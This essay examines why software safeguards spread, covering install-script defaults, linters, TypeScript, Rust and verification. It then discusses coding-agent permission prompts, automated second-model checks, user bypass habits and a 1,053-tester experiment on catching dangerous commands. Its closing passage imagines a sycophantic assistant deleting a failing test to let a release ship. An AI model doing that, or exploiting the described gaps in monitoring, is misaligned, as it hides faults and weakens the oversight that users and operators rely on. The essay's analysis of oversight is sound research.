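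A safe default is easiest to adopt before anyone has built on an unsafe one, and several other package systems also benefited from choosing early. Go has never run code from packages during installation, and PHP's package manager, Composer, never runs the scripts of dependencies. Their users don't have to approve install scripts, because package authors never came to rely on them.

### What dominant platforms can impose

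These cases suggest that a dominant platform can require inconvenient safety measures that a new competitor might be unable to persuade people to accept. PyPI could require two-factor login because publishers had no comparable alternative. A new registry with the same rule would have had to persuade them to do extra work to reach fewer users. Deno seems to fit this pattern too, but it is a weak example because it was also incompatible with npm packages early on.

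pnpm does not fit. It was a challenger, and it blocked install scripts eighteen months before the dominant package manager did. It could do this partly because it used npm's registry, so its users kept access to all the same packages. Most of them had only a few scripts to approve. pnpm also had other attractions, such as storing one copy of a package for several projects and so saving disk space. A programmer who came for those received the safeguard with them.

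The market doesn't seem to have punished pnpm for its choice. pnpm kept the block and then added a cooldown, and npm eventually copied the block. In August 2026 pnpm (2026) released version 12, a Rust rewrite that keeps version 11's commands and settings. The project's website has speed benchmarks and a banner about preventing attacks through packages, so its developers evidently think that safety attracts users, or at least doesn't repel them. Growth in downloads wouldn't be enough to confirm that they're right, because people also choose pnpm for its speed and disk use.

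npm, despite its dominance, had reasons to hesitate. Its users included the owners of countless old projects, who had never asked for stricter rules and would blame npm if an upgrade broke something. It changed its default only after a series of attacks, and after its rivals had shown that most projects could cope without automatic install scripts.

A platform's size may therefore matter less than how easily the people who bear the friction can leave. JavaScript publishers can't easily leave npm's registry, because that is where the users are, but programmers who install packages can switch from npm to pnpm and keep using the same registry. GitHub has accordingly been stricter with publishers. It deleted their old tokens, but for people who install packages it chose a warning over an error and withdrew a change that might have delayed their upgrade. The risk of breaking old projects could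 also explain GitHub's caution about installation, since a rule about installing affects far more people than a rule about publishing.

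## Type checkers, linters and memory-safe languages that also save time

Programmers who switched to pnpm for its speed also got its safeguards. Linters, type checkers and memory-safe languages are far more popular, and may have spread in a similar way. They all flag or reject some code that might have worked, yet millions of programmers use them even when no auditor or dominant platform requires it.

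### Linters and arguments about style

Stephen Johnson wrote the first linter, called lint, at Bell Labs in the 1970s. It looked for likely mistakes in C programs, such as using a variable before giving it a value. In *Lint, a C Program Checker* (1978), Johnson explains that C compilers were fast partly because they did little checking of this kind. A separate program could be slower, and programmers could decide when to run it. They could also turn off particular warnings with special comments in the code.

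Linters are now common, but projects seldom enforce them strictly. In *Analyzing the State of Static Analysis*, Beller, Bholanath and colleagues (2016) studied nine analysis tools for Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby, most of them linters. About 60 percent of the 122 popular open-source projects they surveyed used such a tool, usually without a strict policy on its warnings. They also searched about 168,000 projects for configuration files. Most of the files they found differed only slightly from the tool's defaults, and most never changed after they were created. A typical project seems to install a linter, turn off the few checks that annoy people and then keep the same configuration.

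JavaScript programmers particularly need linters because JavaScript has no compilation step to reveal mistakes before the code runs. Nicholas Zakas created the JavaScript linter ESLint in 2013, mainly so that developers could write their own rules, according to the project's own history. For *Why and How JavaScript Developers Use Linters*, Tómasdóttir, Finavaro Aniche and van Deursen (2017) interviewed 15 developers from well-known open-source projects. The developers used linters to catch errors, but also to keep code consistent, speed up reviews and avoid discussions about style. A team can decide once, in the linter's configuration, whether to use semicolons, instead of arguing about it in every review.

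The same researchers later surveyed 337 JavaScript developers and analysed more than 9,500 configuration files for *The Adoption of JavaScript Linters in Practice* (2020). Most participants in both studies already used a linter, so the studies offer little evidence about why other developers don't. They show that preventing errors was only one of several reasons for using a linter, and that the other reasons would apply even to a team that never made a mistake.

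A popular linter can also bring security checks to people who would not install a security tool. Rafnsson, Giustolisi and colleagues observe that mainstream programmers routinely use linters but often consider static analysis too costly. They wrote ESLint rules that find and automatically fix some common security holes in JavaScript, including certain kinds of SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form. Users get the warnings in a program they already run, though a linter can catch only the simpler versions of these faults.

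The adoption of Ruff, a Python linter that Charlie Marsh released in 2022, is clearer evidence that linter users will switch for speed. Astral, the company Marsh later founded to develop Ruff, advertises it as 10 to 100 times faster than existing linters. One early user reported that Ruff checked 250,000 lines of code in 0.4 seconds, while Pylint, an older linter, took about two and a half minutes. Pandas, SciPy and many other large Python projects have adopted Ruff. In 2025 Astral counted more than 100 million installations of its tools a month, although this includes its package manager, uv, and repeat installations by automated builds.

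Most of Ruff's checks are copied from older tools that were also free, so better protection can't explain why people switched. Pylint has some deeper checks that Ruff lacks, and a team that replaced Pylint gave those up. Speed may not be the only reason people switched, because Ruff also combines several tools and fixes many problems automatically. But all of these features save developers time, and the market rewarded them.

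### How TypeScript lets users switch it off

JavaScript combines values of different kinds without reporting an error. If a shop's web page reads the quantity 3 as text and then adds 1, the result is 31. In TypeScript, a programmer can declare that the quantity must be a number, and the type checker reports an error wherever other code supplies text. The TypeScript compiler removes these declarations and produces ordinary JavaScript, so the program runs wherever JavaScript does.

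A team can convert an existing project one file at a time, and it can turn down the checks in several ways:

- Giving a value the type "any" turns off most checking for that value.
- A special comment silences errors on the next line, and another silences them for a whole file.
- Looser project settings disable entire groups of checks.
- Even when the checker finds errors, the compiler by default still produces a program.

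These options let a team adopt TypeScript with almost no friction and accept more friction later. TypeScript made its strict group of checks the default only in version 6.0, in 2026, when it already had millions of users.

Gao, Bird and Barr, in *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), measured how many JavaScript bugs type checkers can catch. They took 400 bugs that projects on GitHub had already fixed, added type declarations by hand to the code as it stood just before each fix, and ran TypeScript and Facebook's Flow on it. Each checker would have caught about 15 percent of the bugs.

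All these bugs had reached public code, so they had already got past any tests and reviews the projects had. The study leaves out bugs that a type checker would have caught minutes after they were written, which makes 15 percent a conservative estimate. But the researchers knew where each bug was, so they needed only about four or five minutes of work per detected bug. A team that doesn't know where its bugs are has to add declarations throughout its code.

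*To type or not to type* (2017), The Morning Paper's summary of the study, quotes an engineering manager who called any change that prevented 10 percent of bugs "a no-brainer", unless it did something like double development time.

Comparisons of whole projects are less encouraging. *To Type or Not to Type? A Systematic Comparison* (Bogner and Merkel, 2022) examined about 600 JavaScript and TypeScript applications on GitHub. Bug fixes made up a mean of 20.6 percent of the changes in the TypeScript projects and 12.6 percent in the JavaScript ones. Bugs also took about 33 days to fix in the TypeScript projects, compared with 32 in the JavaScript ones. The TypeScript projects scored better on some measures of code quality, and those that used the "any" type less tended to do better still, though these correlations were weak.

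This finding is compatible with that of Gao and colleagues, who compared the same code with and without type checking. TypeScript teams may build more complicated applications or label their bug fixes more carefully, and either could hide a benefit when different projects are compared. But a team looking at other people's projects would see no obvious drop in bugs after a switch to TypeScript, so visible safety gains are unlikely to have driven TypeScript's growth.

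### Did AI make TypeScript popular?

In August 2025 TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript to become the most-used language on GitHub. GitHub reports that TypeScript had gained more than a million contributors in a year, while Python gained about 850,000. TypeScript's designer, Anders Hejlsberg, told GitHub that he had once hoped to interest perhaps a quarter of JavaScript programmers. He started the project because JavaScript gave large teams little help with code that had become too complex to follow.

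GitHub's explanation is that type checks catch mistakes in AI-written code. Its *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* adds the broader argument that developers habitually return to technologies they associate with convenience, and that AI tools influence which ones those are. GitHub has also noted that nearly every major framework for building web pages now sets up new projects in TypeScript. Some of the million new contributors may therefore have kept TypeScript because it was the default.

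Supporters of the safety explanation most often quote the statistic that 94 percent of the compilation errors in AI-written code were type errors. Nazarova (2026), in *Type errors cost our coding agents under 1% of their time*, objects that this shows only which errors stop typed code from compiling, not that coding agents complete more tasks in a typed language.

Nazarova, who runs the Ruby consultancy Evil Martians, compared how coding agents did on public benchmarks made from real problems in open-source projects. Across ten languages, agents solved about 65 percent of equally difficult tasks whether or not the language was typed. TypeScript did no better than plain JavaScript on any of three benchmarks. The agents ran TypeScript's checker in only one run out of ten, so its error messages could hardly have helped them much.

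Evil Martians also ran agents 104 times on one web application, in plain Ruby and with Sorbet and RBS, two systems that add types to Ruby. This time it told the agents to run the type checks. With types, the agents solved 57 to 61 percent of the tasks and spent 20 to 28 percent of their time on the type tools. They solved 58 percent without types. In an earlier experiment that Nazarova cites, the Ruby developer Yusuke Endoh had an agent build a small program 600 times in 15 language setups. The typed languages were 1.4 to 2.6 times slower and more expensive, though Endoh expected types to be more useful in larger programs.

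Evil Martians gets most of its income from work in Ruby, an untyped language, but it published every run and script. The Ruby test was also small. If the runs were evenly divided, each version had about 35, so a real improvement of 15 percentage points could easily have gone undetected. The benchmarks count only finished tasks, so types might still prevent faults that a benchmark's tests miss, or help the person reading the agent's code.

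Still, this evidence is the most direct available, and it doesn't support GitHub's explanation. AI could have helped TypeScript in another way. An agent writes the type declarations itself, so a programmer who once found them tedious now gets them with almost no effort.

### What Rust refuses to compile

In C and C++, the programmer decides when a program releases memory it no longer needs. If the program releases memory too early and then uses it again, an attacker may be able to put harmful data there in between. This is one kind of memory-safety flaw. Another is writing past the end of a list, as in the Android driver that a human reviewer wrongly cleared.

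Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, prevents most such flaws with strict rules about which parts of a program may use a piece of data. Many parts may read a list at the same time, or one part may change it, but not both at once. Suppose a loop goes through a list of orders and deletes the cancelled ones along the way. In C++, the loop can end up reading memory that the list no longer occupies. The Rust compiler rejects the equivalent code, so the programmer has to rewrite it.

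The compiler also rejects some safe code. For example, one part of a program can safely change the first item of a list while another part changes the second, but the compiler usually can't tell that the items are different. Beginners therefore have to learn new ways of arranging their programs as well as new notation, and they can't postpone this as TypeScript users can. Experienced programmers can put code in an "unsafe" block, which permits some operations that the compiler can't check.

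For *Benefits and Drawbacks of Adopting a Secure Programming Language* (2021), Fulton, Chan and colleagues interviewed 16 experienced developers and surveyed 178 people from the Rust community, and identified the steep learning curve as a main drawback. Developers may get past it quickly with an employer's support. When Google surveyed its own Rust programmers in 2022, more than two-thirds felt confident contributing to Rust code within two months, and about half said that within four months they were as productive as in their other languages.

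### Android's results and Rust's small share

Google has published the best-known figures on the benefits of adopting Rust. Its Android team dealt with 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, The Hacker News (2025) reports. In 2025 these flaws made up less than 20 percent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Google (2025) compares this with an industry norm of about 70 percent.

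Google found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. Its historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 flaws per million lines. An estimate from a single flaw is imprecise, but the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval is only about 1.1 flaws per million lines, roughly 1/900 of the C and C++ rate. The difference is probably too large to be explained by researchers having had much longer to search the old code.

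Google adopted Rust for security and was surprised that it also saved time. Google reports that its engineers had to roll back Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and that Rust changes spent 25 percent less time in code review.

The evidence that Rust saves time is weaker than the evidence that it prevents memory flaws. Engineers may choose Rust for new, self-contained components and keep C++ for old code that is harder to change, and the first engineers to learn Rust may be unusually good. But a team notices rollbacks and slow reviews within days or weeks. If Rust causes even half of the difference in rollbacks and review time between the two languages, the team gets back some of the time it spent learning Rust.

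Rust still has a small share of all programming. In the TIOBE index for November 2026, it ranked 11th with 1.63 percent, up from 14th a year earlier, while Python had more than 20 percent (Slashdot's *Rust Leaves Top 10 in TIOBE Index, Making Room for Go* (2026)). TIOBE bases its ratings on search-engine results, which are a crude measure of how much a language is used. Its top 20 includes Fortran but not TypeScript, the leading language on GitHub. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, about 15 percent of respondents reported using Rust. Of those who had used it, 72 percent wanted to continue, a higher share than for any other language.

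So Rust keeps its users well but gains new ones slowly, partly because rewriting working C++ code is expensive and risky, and partly because most programmers already have memory safety. Among TIOBE's ten leading languages, only C and C++ normally rely on programmers to release memory correctly. Python, Java, JavaScript and others mostly release it automatically with a garbage collector, which finds data that the program no longer uses. This makes programs somewhat slower and increases their memory use, but gives programmers less to do.

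Garbage collection is probably the most successful safeguard in programming, though many of its users don't think of it as one. Rust appeals mainly to people who need memory safety but can't tolerate the garbage collector's delays, such as operating system developers.

### Is saved time really the reason?

In all these cases, the people who put up with the check can also benefit from it quickly. A linter ends an argument about style, a type checker catches a misspelled name before the code runs, and a Rust team has fewer changes to roll back. Warnings shown during code review have a similar advantage over nightly lists of warnings. The benefits of preventing a break-in, by contrast, may come years later and go mostly to customers.

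This explanation fits the popular tools, but it is easy to explain a tool's popularity after the fact. One way to test the explanation is to examine its parts separately. Type information lets an editor suggest valid ways to finish a half-typed line, so programmers might like types mainly for these completions. It Will Never Work in Theory's *To Type or Not to Type* (2021) describes a 2015 experiment that separated the effects of types and completion and found that the benefit came from the types themselves.

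Programmers can also get many of TypeScript's code completions without adopting its type checking. Microsoft's popular editor, Visual Studio Code, uses TypeScript's analysis to complete code in plain JavaScript files but doesn't report type errors by default. Completion therefore can't be the main reason to switch to TypeScript, although Microsoft evidently expects more people to want the suggestions than the warnings.

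Saving time may help a safeguard spread, but it doesn't determine which of two similar tools will win. In the study by Gao and colleagues, Flow found almost exactly the same bugs as TypeScript and needed slightly less work per bug. It also gave programmers completions and quick error messages. Yet TypeScript won most of the market, and in 2021 Flow's developers announced that they would concentrate on Facebook's own needs. TypeScript had better editor support, and volunteers had written type descriptions for thousands of JavaScript packages. Newcomers could use those descriptions at once, which gave TypeScript a network effect that Flow couldn't match.

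Google's decision to adopt Rust doesn't fit the pattern perfectly either, because Google chose it for security and discovered later that it also saved time. But when Android has a security hole, Google has to prepare the patches and its reputation suffers, so it had reason to choose Rust even if the language slowed its programmers down.

### Formal verification and AI-written proofs

Formal verification gives far stronger guarantees than a type checker, but far fewer people use it. A programmer writes a specification, which states precisely what the program should do, and then proves mathematically that the code meets it. A small program checks every step of the proof.

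CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that the main stages of its translation preserve a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested several compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no wrong translations in the parts covered by its proof. Most C programmers still use GCC or Clang, which are free, support more features and usually produce faster programs.

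Proofs have also been very expensive. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years, including work on supporting tools (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009, *seL4*). That is about half a working day for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. A company that makes aircraft or cryptographic software might pay for that much work because one fault could be disastrous, but a shop that wants to print delivery dates would not.

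Verification has sometimes saved time or money too. Amazon used Dafny, a language with built-in support for proofs, to replace the program that checks whether its cloud customers' requests are authorised. The new version was about three times faster, because engineers could try bold optimisations and rely on the prover to catch their mistakes. Amazon runs this program about a billion times a second and benefits directly from the speed. Few companies have a program where such a speedup would cover the cost of a proof.

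AI has greatly reduced the work of writing proofs since 2025. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave general-purpose language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus, which verifies Rust code, and 27 percent in Lean, where a programmer usually has to spell out more of the proof. Users don't have to trust the model's reasoning, because the checker rejects any incorrect proof.

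By early 2026 AI agents could verify complete pieces of software. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, had Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A person might have needed months for such a proof. Agents thus remove much of the work that kept verification rare. Verification could even save reviewers time, if they can read a one-page specification instead of thousands of lines of AI-written code. Users would then benefit from it as quickly as they do from a type checker.

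The reviewer would still have to notice what the specification leaves out. Kiran Gopinathan, a programming-languages researcher, soon tested the verified compression library with automatically generated files. One file crashed it, because nobody had proved anything about the part that reads archives. Another exposed a memory-safety flaw in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof had assumed to be correct.

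## Permission prompts in coding agents

Type checkers and proofs examine the code a coding agent writes, but the agent also acts on the user's computer. It may delete a folder, install a package or send a file over the internet, and these actions may leave no trace in the finished code. Makers of coding agents first handled such actions with permission prompts. Many users found ways to avoid the prompts, and by autumn 2026 one of the leading agents no longer showed most of them by default.

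### How an agent asks, and how users stop it asking

A coding agent combines a language model, which requests actions, with a program that carries them out. Suppose the programmer at the online shop asks an agent to fix the delivery dates. The model issues requests to read a file, change it, and then run the tests with a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system. The program can pause before any of these steps and show the request to the user, who can usually approve that action, approve all similar ones from then on, or refuse. If the user refuses, the agent normally looks for another way to do the task.

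The agent waits at each prompt until somebody answers. A programmer who starts a long task and goes to lunch may come back to find that the agent stopped after a minute to ask about a harmless command. There are four main ways to avoid this:

- An allow-rule approves a class of actions in advance, such as every command that starts the project's tests.
- A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. The agent can work inside those limits without asking.
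- An automated check passes actions to a second AI model, which approves or blocks them in the user's place.
- With no checks at all, the agent can do anything that the user's own account can do.

People easily write allow-rules that are broader than they realize. A rule that permits every command beginning with "python", for example, permits almost anything, because Python is a general programming language. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because the user has to configure each new capability. Automated checks use extra computing and sometimes make mistakes, while running without checks has no drawback until something goes wrong.

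### Current modes and defaults

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before every file change and shell command. In March 2026 Anthropic added an optional "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle path between constant prompts and no checks. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August. Anthropic extended this to every plan on 25 September, according to the blogger timwei's *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (2026).

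According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, some sessions still run in the older Manual mode. These are sessions started by a script, unless the script sets another mode, and sessions in organisations that use the product's settings for US health-privacy law.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies mainly on a sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default in which the agent can edit files and run commands inside the project's folder without asking, but needs the user's approval to change files elsewhere or go online. The user can turn on Auto-review, a second model, to answer these requests instead. Codex recommends a read-only mode for folders without version control, where mistakes are harder to undo.

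| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about most changes and commands | Manual mode | Read-only mode |
| Isolates the agent | Optional sandbox | Default, with prompts at the sandbox's limits |
| Checks actions with a second model | Default (auto mode) | Optional (Auto-review) |
| Runs with few or no checks | Bypass mode | Full access |

Codex also used to accept a "full-auto" option, which ran the agent in the sandbox without prompts. OpenAI never listed it in the program's help text, but *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that many scripts used it because it was the easiest way to run the agent unattended. OpenAI removed the option in 2026, though users can still turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox. In November, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) still described Codex as running commands within file and network limits that the user controls.

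Two other popular products also combine prompts with limits on what the agent can do. The command-line version of GitHub's Copilot lets the user approve an action once or for a whole session. GitHub's coding agent can save its work to a separate branch, but not directly to the project's main one. In October 2025, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, began running most shell commands on Macs in a sandbox without internet access by default.

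### What users do with prompts and plans

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If approving a prompt counts as taking no positive action, 97 percent of the prompts are effective false positives, far above Google's 10 percent limit for analyzers.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 percent of the requested actions are harmless, even a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 percent of them. The rise from 93 percent in March might mean that people were paying less attention or that the agent was requesting fewer bad actions.

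Users' settings are better evidence that they dislike the prompts. Users began a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed, and 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or set the tool to run shell commands without prompting.

By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5 percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had rules for Python or similar programs that had the same effect in practice. It isn't clear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so either almost half or about a quarter of active users had in effect stopped the prompts for shell commands.

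OpenAI saw the same behaviour among its own staff, a sizable minority of whom let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026). These staff presumably know more than most people about what such a rule lets an agent do.

Users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. In plan mode, Claude Code studies the code and describes the changes it would make, and it normally edits nothing until the user approves. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, so somebody who reads every request will find one to reject in fewer than three plans, compared with about 33 permission prompts.

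This suggests that people accept friction when their answer is likely to matter to them. A plan usually comes once per task, while prompts can come dozens or hundreds of times a day. Users can check a plan against what they wanted the agent to do, but to judge a shell command, they may have to work out the effects of a line of code they have never seen. A bad plan can also waste an afternoon, so spending a few minutes correcting it is worthwhile even for someone who doesn't care about safety.

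The two rejection rates aren't strictly comparable. A user who rejects a plan can keep planning and tell the agent what to change, so many rejections may be ordinary requests for revision. Some people also choose plan mode because they want to review the agent's approach. The rates therefore don't imply that users would stop 39 percent of dangerous actions if the agent presented them as plans.

Developers' accounts of when they step in support this explanation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Sixty-five percent said they intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54 percent because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The last figure may be lower partly because agents seldom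 attempt such commands.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request among routine ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study, and they worked in an environment set up for it. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

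The testers refused it 143 times, or in 13.6 percent of cases. Auto mode's automated check blocked the same commands 937 times, or in 89.0 percent. Anthropic also reports that the check alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped 6. Subtraction gives the rest:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
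| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the check and the person would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent, which is only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone would have stopped. To get this benefit, the user would have to answer every prompt in every session.

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6 percent, they would have caught about 16. A second safeguard is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers missed most of these commands too. Perhaps the commands also looked less alarming to people.

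People stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. Anthropic's own best-practice guide, as quoted by timwei, describes it in Manual mode: "After the tenth approval you're clicking through rather than reviewing." The automated check did equally well however long the session lasted.

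Anthropic sells the product, designed the comparison and benefits from the result. The testers were also not working on their own code, had no customer database to lose, and knew somebody was evaluating them. They may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer connected to a live system might look much more carefully.

The experiment is good evidence that an automated check stops more dangerous commands than a bored person does, but weaker evidence that an alert person would add nothing to the check. To do better than the check, real developers would have to stop more than 89 percent of dangerous commands, over six times the testers' rate. They could be useful alongside it at a much lower rate. If they caught half of the 116 commands that the check missed, the share stopped would rise to about 94.5 percent.

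It also leaves out the check's false alarms. A check that blocked every action would have scored 100 percent but been useless. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May 2026 had included at least one blocked action. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many blocks were justified.

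Real sessions showed a difference in the same direction as the experiment. Anthropic re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded the severity. Users chose their own modes, so riskier work in the manual sessions could account for some of the difference. The safety systems may also have flagged the two kinds of session at different rates, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how common harm is across all sessions.

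The developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour. But Willison notes that the check missed 11 percent of the commands, and would like more independent confirmation of its safety. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm. Such isolation limits the damage even when both the check and the user make a mistake.

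### Careful reviewers who don't read prompts

University researchers who don't sell a coding agent have also found that people skip prompts, though their evidence comes from self-reports. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64 percent said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools.

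Developers who carefully reviewed their agents' code were almost as likely as other developers to approve actions without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard of and how many prompts they saw. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical or operational harm also reported more approvals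 without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

Approving an action without studying it can be reasonable if the action is familiar or easy to undo. The survey also had no question about allow-rules, so some respondents may have already limited which prompts they saw. Most respondents lived in the United States, and the researchers discarded many suspicious responses, some probably from bots.

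Developers who inspected diffs, which show which lines have changed, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of request without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A prompt that listed the files a command would delete might similarly be easier to judge than the command itself, but nobody in the survey tried one.

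*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how some developers become less careful with permission requests. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Almost 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them, and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again. Another said that answering every few seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

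About 77 percent of respondents still said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. People can overstate their caution in such answers. In the same survey, 70 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, but people in a separate test caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were different and the survey respondents may have been thinking of their own projects.

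Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers against treating repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants, since people also approve because they are tired or in a hurry. The same caution applies to allow-rules. In an experiment by Yan that they cite, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules the participants wrote in advance blocked less unwanted behaviour than prompts or automated review of each action. Participants set most of the rules to "ask", then approved most of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

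### From approving actions to watching the agent

People who approve fewer actions individually may supervise an agent in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by experience level, before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent.

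Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong.

This is plausible, but other explanations are possible. Experienced users may set harder tasks, on which agents need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, because those who disliked the tool or had a bad accident may have quit. The default at the time required approval for each action, and new users may not have found the setting that turned this off.

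Monitoring an agent is a poor substitute for permission prompts when an action is fast and irreversible. A user has time to interrupt an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but can't react quickly enough if it deletes a database in a fraction of a second. In the same study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the figure is similar for coding, prompts are most useful for fewer than one action in a hundred, provided that those actions can be identified beforehand.

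Developers seem to want roughly what companies say their automated checks provide, a safeguard with less friction. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give an agent more autonomy. Two-thirds of the answers mentioned reliability, but 59 percent also asked for limits on what the agent could do, a clearer view of what it was doing, or a way to undo its mistakes. One developer wanted to set the limits in advance "without having to supervise every action".

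### Did the market punish the prompt or reward a cheaper check?

If the safeguard in question is human approval, Anthropic's change of default in August 2026 looks like the market punishing it. Many users had been avoiding permission prompts, and Anthropic then stopped showing most of them by default. In its announcement, Anthropic also advertised gains in output, including longer unattended work and more finished pull requests.

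The new default mainly affects people who had never chosen a mode. Those who had set one keep it unless they accept a one-time offer to switch. So the change is most likely to remove prompts for people who had left them on, some of whom may have been reading them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22 percent of respondents refused blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time. Users who want the prompts back can return to Manual mode, but they have to notice the change first.

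The other interpretation is that users rejected the effort the safeguard required and accepted protection when it required less. Auto mode still blocks actions, and in Anthropic's experiment it blocked many more of the dangerous ones than people did. While it is on, it also ignores the broadest allow-rules, so it checks Python commands even if the user had exempted all of them. If it blocks an agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

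An automated check can remove most permission prompts. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative example from inside OpenAI, in which Codex takes 10,000 actions and 9,280 stay within the sandbox and need no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but Auto-review approves 713 of them and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of the seven, so only three reach a person. Somebody who sees three prompts instead of 720 may well read them, so an automated check can also make the remaining prompts more useful.

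Anthropic reports that auto mode users on team and enterprise plans ship about 25 percent more pull requests. This figure doesn't isolate the mode's effect, because these users chose to adopt it, and early adopters may already have been more productive, more experienced with agents or working on tasks that suit long unattended runs. Pull requests also vary in size and quality, so these users may not be doing 25 percent more useful work.

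If a developer answers 100 permission prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each, that takes about 17 minutes, or 3.5 percent of an eight-hour day. Saving that time can't by itself raise output by a quarter. The rest of the gain would have to come from agents no longer waiting for answers, from developers losing their concentration less often, or from differences between the people who adopted auto mode and those who didn't.

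A better comparison is possible because the default changed at different times for different customers. Auto mode became the default for teams on 14 August and, according to timwei, for enterprise customers six weeks later. If output and serious accidents changed for teams during those six weeks but not for enterprises, the new default would be a likely cause. Only Anthropic has the data to check this, and its announcement came too early to include that data.

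On present evidence, the market punished interruptions more clearly than it punished safety. Users readily reject plans, still want limits on what agents can do, and accept checks that don't interrupt their work. But their behaviour doesn't show that they value the automated check. When Anthropic announced the new default, it stopped charging most users for the extra computing the check needs, so nobody knows whether they would have paid for it.

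Users who bypass all checks are a harder test because they already have the speed that auto mode offers. They accounted for a quarter of interactive sessions in the August figures, although some users had been able to choose auto mode since March. If many of them now switch, they will be accepting a safeguard without gaining any speed. If they don't, even a check with very little friction may be more than they will tolerate.

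## Whether developers prefer assistants that agree and comply

If the programmer at the online shop wants to delete a failing test so that a release can go out, a good coding assistant will point out that the test has found a real fault, but an agreeable one, which researchers usually call sycophantic, may just delete the test. Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings, so if people rate agreement highly, later versions may object less.

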